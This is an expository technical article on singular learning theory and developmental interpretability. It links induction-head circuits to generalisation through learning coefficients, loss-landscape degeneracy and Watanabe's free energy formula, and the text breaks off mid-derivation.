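# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability as a link between circuits and generalisation

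## Circuits, generalisation statistics and the proposed link

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that relates how well a model learns from data to the geometry of its errors, meaning how the error rises or stays level as the model's adjustable numbers change. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it over more than two decades. Developmental interpretability is a younger research programme that applies the theory to neural networks during training to find out when and why their internal mechanisms form. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes the aim of developmental interpretability as a predictive theory of how networks learn.

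The programme tries to connect explanations of the mechanism inside a single trained network with statistical explanations of how far success on the training examples carries over to new ones. These two kinds of explanation have mostly developed separately.

### Parameters, losses and two ways of learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written together as $w$. A language model takes a stretch of text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of 99 per cent costs 0.01. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples,

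$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

where $x_i$ is the preceding text and $y_i$ the token that followed. The population loss $L(w)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody has that whole distribution, so researchers estimate $L(w)$ on test examples that they kept out of training.

Engineers train networks by gradient descent. They start from random parameters and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

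$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_n(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice they compute each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. If the loss is a height above every possible setting of the parameters, the result is a loss landscape, and a training run is a path that mostly leads downhill. In a large network this landscape has millions or billions of dimensions, and a great many different points in it have about the same low loss.

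A Bayesian learner works differently. It begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and the data turn this into a posterior:

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}.$$

If a Bayesian learner gives two settings of a network's weights equal prior density, and one has an average loss 0.1 higher over 100 examples, that setting's posterior density is about 22,000 times lower. The learner produces a distribution over weights that concentrates as data accumulate, rather than following a path to a final set of weights. Most theorems of singular learning theory are about this kind of learner, but almost nobody trains large networks this way.

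### The induction head as an example of a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The standard example comes from transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed very small transformers with only attention layers and found a pair of heads that together continue repeated text.

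In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that the previous token was "cat". At the final "cat", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one. Here that position is "sat", so the head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The later head is the induction head, and the two heads together are the induction circuit. The later head depends on information that the earlier one has already written, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

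*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads in any transformer by feeding it a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and make that token more likely as the output (copying). Because the random sequence never occurred in training, a memorised table of common word pairs does not help, so a head that passes is following a rule that holds whatever the tokens are. Anyone who knows the circuit can therefore predict something about the model's behaviour on text quite unlike its training data.

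Researchers test whether a circuit does what its description implies by removing or replacing a head's output and measuring how the predictions change. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 such removals in a study of 34 transformers. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the tendency of predictions to improve as the preceding text gets longer. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) showed in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing the heads with high induction scores damages a language model's recall of ordered lists more than removing random heads does.

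"Find the earlier occurrence and copy" is a simplification. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can match softly, blending estimates from longer and shorter stretches of matching context. Interventions also have weaknesses. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the measured effect depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing output, and that when several heads share a role, removing any one of them may have no measurable effect.

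### The statistical account

Classical statistical learning theory asks for much less detail. Its central quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training sample and its error on new examples from the same distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a clear account of how the theory bounds this gap. One considers the whole class of models that the learner could return. If the class is not too flexible, then for a large enough sample, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

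$$|L_n(h) - L(h)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the class at once},$$

where $L_n$ and $L$ now stand for the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Since the bound covers every model simultaneously, it covers whichever one training happens to return. Nobody has to look inside.

The flexibility of the class is called its capacity. For problems with two labels, the usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension three, because they can split some set of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. A guarantee of this kind exists exactly when capacity is finite, and it is tighter when capacity is lower. A class with few parameters can still have high capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of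 curves $\sin \alpha x$, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Large neural networks fit this account badly, a point made famous by an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with labels assigned at random. One network, a version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images both times. On test images it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels, with no technique used to discourage overfitting, and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise.

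The two runs used the same architecture, size, optimiser and settings, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A bound that depends only on these shared features has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it cannot explain the 14-point one. This rules out the VC dimension here, along with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels and is therefore near its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability, which measures how much the learned model can change when one training example does, also fails because it is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

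The classical theorems still hold, but these networks do not meet their conditions, and a class without a worst-case guarantee may still do well on the data it is given in practice. But a measure that separates the two runs must take the data into account, and probably also the particular solution that training reached. Many researchers have proposed that training favours simple solutions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these proposals usually lack a theorem connecting the chosen kind of simplicity to generalisation, and so assume the connection without arguing for it.

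Singular learning theory answers this objection better than most approaches do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that one number, the learning coefficient (roughly, an effective count of the parameter directions that the data constrain), governs both a Bayesian learner's preference for simpler solutions and its generalisation error. The theorem is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover SGD, so the objection still partly applies to real networks.

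### Why neither account does the other's work

A complete description of a model's induction circuit would explain how the model continues a repeated phrase. It would not explain why training produced this circuit rather than, say, a larger store of common word pairs, because it contains no quantity on which the alternatives could be compared. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without the origins of a model, "you don't understand why anything works". Simon and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability has generally prioritised describing mechanisms over explaining how and why they form.

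Those origins can also be studied without singular learning theory. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent directly in a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head, which appears after a time that grows with the square of the context length. A geometric explanation has to offer something this kind of analysis does not, and the most plausible advantage is that it applies to networks too complicated to solve by hand.

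Conversely, generalisation statistics can leave open which rule a network has learned. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies small transformers that learn to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit their training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second check and fails the first. If the training and test data come from a distribution that contains no such strings, both rules have zero training and test error, and therefore no generalisation gap. These statistics do not determine how the network will classify ")(".

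"Generalisation" has two meanings here. In the classical theory, it means performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. People who worry about deployed AI systems often use it to mean behaviour on kinds of input that training did not contain, which depends heavily on the algorithm inside the network. A theory could explain the first kind of generalisation without helping to explain the second.

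### The proposed link

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the two accounts. The paper is motivated by a practical problem. Developers steer language models mostly by choosing training data, but have little idea how changing the data changes behaviour. In the proposed explanation, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training shapes the finished model's internal structure, including its circuits. That structure then determines how the model generalises. Timaeus, the research organisation where several of the paper's authors work, uses the term "S4 correspondence" for the match between four kinds of structure, those of the data, the loss landscape, the training process and the model.

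The induction head is one example of how the chain would work. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so parameter settings that exploit the repetition have a lower loss than settings that ignore it. These settings form a lower region of the loss landscape. If gradient descent reaches that region, the model acquires an induction circuit and will then continue repeated sequences that did not appear in its training data.

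The geometry of the loss landscape, meaning the pattern of directions in which the loss rises or stays flat, depends on how the network computes. If an attention head does nothing useful, its weights can change freely without affecting the loss. Once the head carries out part of a computation, many of the same changes make the predictions worse, while others still leave the loss unchanged because a shift in one component compensates for a shift in another. This gives reason to expect a link between geometry and mechanism, but as Ji and colleagues point out, a change in geometry does not by itself reveal which computation changed.

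*You Are What You Eat* is a position paper, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The mathematics is strongest for how data and landscape determine the posterior. The step from landscape to training applies that mathematics to SGD, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily reach the parameters that the posterior makes most probable. In the last step, the connection between internal structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified", they write. The proposal therefore depends on three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

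If local geometry tracks circuits, measurements around a network's current parameters should change when a circuit forms, and the change should appear in the components that make up the circuit. Many quantities change together as a network trains, so a shared trend is not enough to show a link. Ji and colleagues made the first such comparison in a pretrained language model, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, for a circuit that matches brackets. Changes in a simple measure of curvature correlated with changes in the components' causal effects, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but this largely reflected a trend common to the whole model.

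The geometry of the loss landscape may explain which circuit training selects. For a Bayesian learner, if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient gets more posterior weight as data accumulate. Wang and Murfet build on this rule but say that its extension to SGD "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

If geometry predicts generalisation, a geometric measure of a trained network should predict its error on new examples better than older complexity measures do. Predicting how the bracket classifier will handle a particular input, such as ")(", is harder, and no theorem about average error on the training distribution covers it.

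## Degenerate loss landscapes and the learning coefficient

Answering all three questions requires a number that describes the loss landscape around a solution. Singular learning theory uses the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. In the models of classical statistics, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far smaller.

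### Why networks are singular

Consider a network with one hidden unit and two weights, $a$ and $b$, that computes $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. If the correct output is always zero, apart from random noise, the network is right whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The best weights therefore form two lines that cross at the origin, and no amount of data will narrow them down to a single point.

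The excess population loss is $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$, where $w_0$ is any setting with the lowest possible loss. Near the origin, $\tanh(bx)$ is close to $bx$, so for this network $K$ is close to a constant times $a^2b^2$.

Classical statistics deals with an optimum by zooming in until the loss looks like a bowl:

$$K(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w_0)^{\top} H\,(w-w_0),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This works if there is a single best point and the loss curves upward in every direction from it. On the cross, neither condition holds. Along each arm one direction is completely flat. At the origin every second derivative is zero, yet the loss is not flat there, because a diagonal step with $a = b = t$ raises it in proportion to $t^4$.

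Statisticians describe the same failure through the Fisher information matrix,

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x,w)\;\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x,w)^{\top}\right],$$

which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. If a step in direction $v$ leaves the network's function unchanged, then $v^{\top} I v = 0$ and the matrix has lost rank. (For a model that can represent the truth exactly, $I$ and $H$ coincide at the optimum.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow Watanabe in calling a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere. Any other model is singular. A degenerate point is one from which some direction changes the loss more slowly than quadratically, or not at all. Geometers reserve the word "singularity" for places like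 the centre of the cross, where the set of best weights stops being a smooth curve or surface.

Neural networks are singular for several reasons. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the network's output. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Degeneracy is also common in practice. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) cites several studies of deep networks that found a large share of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the loss along the Hessian's principal directions, at or near zero.

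### The volume law

Since the bowl is unavailable, the theory measures volume. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights, within some bounded region, whose excess loss is below $\varepsilon$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the central result. If $K$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero

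$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number, and its multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and the number of weights. When $\lambda$ is small, the volume falls slowly as the tolerance tightens, so a comparatively large share of weight space remains acceptable.

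Four small examples show the range of behaviour. In each, the weights lie between $-1$ and $1$.

| Excess loss $K$ | Volume $V(\varepsilon)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share of all weights at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon) + 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

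For $K = w^2$, the acceptable weights run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$, the interval is wider because the loss rises more slowly near $w = 0$. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable weights fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The product $w_1^2 w_2^2$ is the cross again, which *Math for AI safety* also uses as its basic singular example. A point is acceptable if $|w_1 w_2| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a given $w_1$, this lets $w_2$ range up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|w_1|$ on either side of zero, or up to the edge of the square if that comes first. Adding up these strips over all $w_1$ gives

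$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 4\int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1}\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1 = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The logarithm, and therefore $m = 2$, comes from the crossing, where the two arms of the acceptable region merge and widen. This model has two weights but the same exponent as a regular model with one.

For a regular model with $d$ parameters, the quadratic approximation holds and the acceptable region is an ellipsoid. Its volume is

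$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C_d\,\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where $C_d$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. Hence $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The curvature affects only the constant, so all regular minima with the same number of parameters have the same $\lambda$. This also explains why people describe $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues give another reading, in terms of information: once the tolerance is small, halving it costs about $\lambda$ further bits to specify the acceptable region.

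### Local values

The value of $\lambda$ for the whole landscape may have little to do with the particular weights $w^*$ of a trained network. Lau and colleagues therefore consider only a small ball around $w^*$, which they assume to be a local minimum of the population loss. They measure the volume of the weights in this ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. The exponent is then the local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$, or LLC.

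The function $K = w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero on both axes. Near a point on the horizontal axis, away from the origin, $w_1^2$ is nearly constant and $K$ behaves like $w_2^4$, so the LLC is 1/4. Near a point on the vertical axis, also away from the origin, $K$ behaves like $w_1^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. Both points have the lowest possible loss. The coefficient for the whole landscape is the smallest of the local values, here 1/4, because the part that shrinks most slowly eventually holds nearly all the volume. For the same reason, a larger ball can lower an LLC but never raise it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. The choice of radius therefore matters when a more degenerate solution lies nearby.

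The coefficient also depends on the target function. The two-weight tanh network has $\lambda = 1/2$ when the target is zero. When the target is $\tanh(x)$, only the settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ fit it, the loss curves upward in every direction from both, and $\lambda$ is 1. The architecture is the same, but the network needs its hidden unit to fit $\tanh(x)$, so neither weight is free to vary. This dependence on the target is the main reason to expect $\lambda$ to rise when a circuit forms.

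### What resolution of singularities contributes

Nobody can sketch the acceptable region of a real network and read off its volume. Watanabe's solution was to use a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, known as resolution of singularities. It guarantees that, however tangled the set of best weights is, one can describe the weights by new coordinates $u$, through a map $w = g(u)$, in which the loss becomes a plain product of even powers:

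$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}.$$

In the new coordinates, the best weights lie on flat coordinate planes that cross at right angles, like the cross above. The map $g$ stretches some regions and squeezes others, so one also has to keep track of how it changes volume. The theorem ensures that this factor is a product of powers too, $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, times a function that is never zero. The integral for the volume then splits into one-dimensional pieces, and

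$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

where the minimum runs over all the coordinates and over all the patches that it takes to cover the space. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for the minimum.

For $w^4$, no change of coordinates is necessary, and $k = 2$ and $h = 0$ give 1/4. For $w_1^2 w_2^2$, both coordinates give 1/2, and the tie makes $m = 2$. The bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is not a product, but the substitution $w_1 = u_1$, $w_2 = u_1u_2$ turns it into $u_1^2(1 + u_2^2)$. The factor $1 + u_2^2$ is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. The factor $u_1^2$ gives $k_1 = 1$, and the substitution multiplies areas by $|u_1|$, so $h_1 = 1$. The formula then gives $(1+1)/2 = 1$, as before.

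Many different maps $g$ work, and Watanabe explains that they all give the same $\lambda$ and $m$. The learning coefficient is easier to compute when a loss separates into parts that share no weights. It is the sum of the parts' coefficients if the parts are added, and the smallest of them if the parts are multiplied.

### Exact values, and the contrast with parameter count

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a given model is hard. Miki Aoyagi has worked out many of the known cases. *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) solved reduced-rank regression, which amounts to a linear network with one hidden layer. Aoyagi later extended the solution to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. *Singular leaning coefficients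 and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates that formula, adds bias terms and treats three-layer ReLU networks.

In deep linear networks, the parameter count $d$ can be a poor guide to the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose every layer is ten units wide and the target is the zero map. With one matrix, the model is regular and has 100 weights, so $\lambda$ is 50. Aoyagi's formula gives 37.5 for two matrices and 27.5 for ten, even though the ten-matrix network has 1,000 weights and $d/2$ is 500. Lau and colleagues plotted the formula for many randomly drawn architectures and also found that $\lambda$ tended to fall with depth.

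If the target is an invertible map instead, $\lambda$ is 50 at every depth, and symmetry accounts for this value exactly. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers leaves the function unchanged, so each gap between layers gives 100 directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. Ten layers have nine gaps, so 900 of the 1,000 weights are redundant, and $\lambda$ is half of the remaining 100. The drop to 27.5 for the zero target must have another cause.

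In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) proved a general version of this split for networks whose activation function is a power. Let $d$ now stand for the number of weights minus the number of symmetry directions. If symmetry is the only source of degeneracy, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$. Let $r$ be the rank of the map from weights to functions at a given setting, meaning the number of independent directions in which a small step changes the function to first order. The coefficient falls below $d/2$ only where $r$ is less than $d$, and there it is at most $(d+r)/4$. Symmetry directions therefore lower $\lambda$ only by removing redundant parameters from the count. Swapping hidden units does not lower it, since it only produces separate copies of a solution. The larger reductions come from solutions that leave part of the network's capacity unused.

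Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, studied tanh networks with one hidden layer that learn the zero function. With one input, one output and 100 hidden units, the network has 200 weights and $\lambda$ is exactly 5. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, it has two million weights and $\lambda$ is at most about 13,737. If the larger network's input weights are fixed at random values, only its million output weights can change. The model is then regular, and its $\lambda$ is 500,000. Training the input weights as well therefore reduces $\lambda$ at least 36-fold. The contrast is this extreme because the zero target makes every hidden unit redundant.

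The learning coefficient is known exactly for only a few models, including restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayesian networks and some tree-shaped models with hidden variables. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) finds the exact value for any polynomial loss in two variables with rational coefficients. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for general three-layer networks. Aoyagi's result for deep linear networks assumes that the true function is linear and that the network can represent it, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes. No exact values are available for transformers, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling weights near the trained ones.

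### The contrast with flatness

The learning coefficient resembles the older idea of flatness. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks in flat regions of the loss landscape generalise better because their weights can be described less precisely without harming performance. Later researchers usually measured flatness by the Hessian, for instance by its largest eigenvalue or its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues).

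Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that common measures of flatness cannot by themselves explain generalisation. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ changes the Hessian but not the function, so the network generalises equally well. They proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. The volume of the low-loss region is also a poor measure of flatness, because in a ReLU network with one hidden layer it is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights.

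For example, if a network with two weights computes $w_1w_2x$ and the target is $x$, then $K = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ up to a constant factor. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function. The trace of the Hessian is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, while the LLC is 1/2 at both.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near a given point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the new volume lies between $c_1V(\varepsilon)$ and $c_2V(\varepsilon)$. This can alter the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. The infinite volumes do not arise either, because the LLC is defined using only weights inside a ball.

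Without the smoothness condition, the exponent can change. Substituting $w = v^3$ turns $K = w^2$ into $v^6$, and the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/6 if volume is measured uniformly in $v$. This substitution is invertible, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. Dinh and colleagues include some reparameterisations of this kind in the family they use for a one-dimensional illustration. The exponent stays at 1/2 for a Bayesian learner that carries its prior over to the new variable, because the transformed prior contributes a factor of $v^2$.

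Defenders of flatness have replied to the rescaling objection. *Flatness is a False Friend* observes that rescaling can also make the gradient arbitrarily large, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent. *Flatness After All?* (2025) attributes the problem to an unstated choice of metric, the rule for measuring distance between weights, and notes that specifying a metric makes the Hessian at a minimum independent of the parameterisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix as the metric. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), studies with invariant measures have again found that flatter solutions tend to generalise better. However, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) points out that one popular measure, relative flatness, still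 changes when a classifier merely becomes more confident in the same answers.

Invariance alone does not distinguish $\lambda$ from other measures, but there is a stronger argument for it, which is that curvature is the wrong quantity to use at a degenerate point. The losses $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. Some earlier authors scored a minimum by $\log\det H$, which is minus infinity if even one direction is flat. Using the Fisher matrix as a metric has the same problem, because that matrix also loses rank in a singular network.

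The coefficient $\lambda$ gives only the exponent and omits the constant $c$, which can matter a great deal at a realistic tolerance. For example, $K = w^2/10{,}000$, a very wide bowl, has a higher coefficient than $K = w^4$ (1/2 against 1/4), yet at a tolerance of 0.0001 the bowl's acceptable region is ten times as wide. The region for $w^4$ is wider only when the tolerance falls below one hundred-millionth. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the local volume itself.

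A low $\lambda$ also does not imply that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity, at $w = 1$, has $\lambda = 1/2$. The lookup table, at $w = 0$, has $\lambda = 1/16$, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat there. The coefficient measures how hard a function is for a particular model to pin down, and someone who designs the model perversely can make nonsense cheap. Lau and colleagues think that real networks may be better behaved, since their weights act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave this as a conjecture.

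## How a Bayesian learner chooses between competing solutions

A Bayesian learner's posterior assigns each region of weight space a probability by integrating over all the settings in that region. One region can therefore be more probable than another because its best setting fits the data better or because it contains more settings that fit almost as well as its best one. The volume law measures the second advantage, and Watanabe's free energy formula shows how the two trade off as the number of examples grows.

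### The free energy formula

The free energy of a model is

$$F_n = -\log \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, dw.$$

The integral is the constant that normalises the posterior. It is also the probability that the model assigned to the whole sample in advance, averaged over the prior, so a low free energy means that the model and its prior together predicted the data well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) rewrites the same quantity as

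$$F_n = \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}\left[nL_n(w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The first term is the cost of errors on the sample, and the second is the cost of narrowing down the weights to avoid those errors.

Restricting the integral to a region $A$ gives the local free energy $F_n(A)$. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-F_n(A)}$, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight.

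For large $n$ the free energy has the expansion

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + C_n + R_n, \qquad C_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

where $w_0$ is a setting with the lowest population loss, $C_n$ is the penalty for complexity, and $R_n$ is a random remainder that does not grow with $n$. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved an early version for models such as neural networks. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives this general form with its conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the weights must lie in a closed, bounded region. All the best settings must make the same predictions. The log-probabilities must also be analytic functions of the weights. That condition excludes many ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

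The last condition limits the noise in the difference between an example's loss at $w$ and its loss at $w_0$. The square of this difference, averaged over examples, must be at most a constant times $K(w)$, the excess population loss. This always holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but it can fail for a singular model that cannot represent it.

### Where the terms come from

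The leading terms follow from the volume law if one starts with the population loss and ignores sampling noise. Since $L(w) = L(w_0) + K(w)$, the integrand contains a fixed factor $e^{-nL(w_0)}$, which contributes $nL(w_0)$ to the free energy. The other factor is $e^{-nK(w)}$. It is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$, and has already fallen to 0.00005 where $K$ is $10/n$. The integral is therefore roughly the volume of the weights with excess loss below $1/n$:

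$$V(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}.$$

Minus the logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, plus a constant. A more careful calculation, which adds up the contributions from every level of loss, changes only the constant:

$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\,dw = \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds \approx c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. For $K = w^2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the rough estimate $V(1/n)$ is 0.020 and the exact integral is 0.0177.

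A real learner has the training loss, not the population loss. Watanabe handles the difference by writing the excess training loss $K_n$ as

$$nK_n(w) = nK(w) - \sqrt{nK(w)}\;\xi_n(w),$$

where $\xi_n$ is a random function whose typical size does not grow with $n$. In the part of weight space that matters, $nK$ is around 1, so the noise term is around 1 too and affects only the remainder. The difficulty is that $\xi_n$ takes the form 0/0 at the best weights. Hironaka's change of coordinates, together with the noise condition, makes the division possible.

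In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and the formula reduces to

$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n,$$

where $\hat w$ is the setting that fits the sample best. (Using $\hat w$ instead of $w_0$ changes the total by an amount that does not grow with $n$.) This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes. The data determine each parameter to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each parameter costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$.

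The BIC can penalise a singular model far too heavily. Aoyagi's formula gave $\lambda = 27.5$ for the deep linear network with ten matrices, 1,000 weights and a target of zero. With 10,000 examples, the BIC's penalty for that network is about 4,605, while $\lambda\log n$ is about 253.

Within a single regular model, the complexity penalty is the same everywhere, so it cancels when we compare two regions of parameter space. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* explains that in a singular model the penalty can differ between regions, and it then helps determine which one the learner favours.

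### Two solutions in competition

Suppose that a network has two good regions. Region $A$ contains a simpler solution, in the sense of a lower learning coefficient, and region $B$ a more accurate one. Let $\Delta L = L_A - L_B$ be the accuracy advantage of $B$ and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ its extra complexity, both positive. Applying the expansion to each region and keeping only the two largest terms gives

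$$\frac{\text{posterior weight of } B}{\text{posterior weight of } A} \approx \exp\left(n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\log n\right).$$

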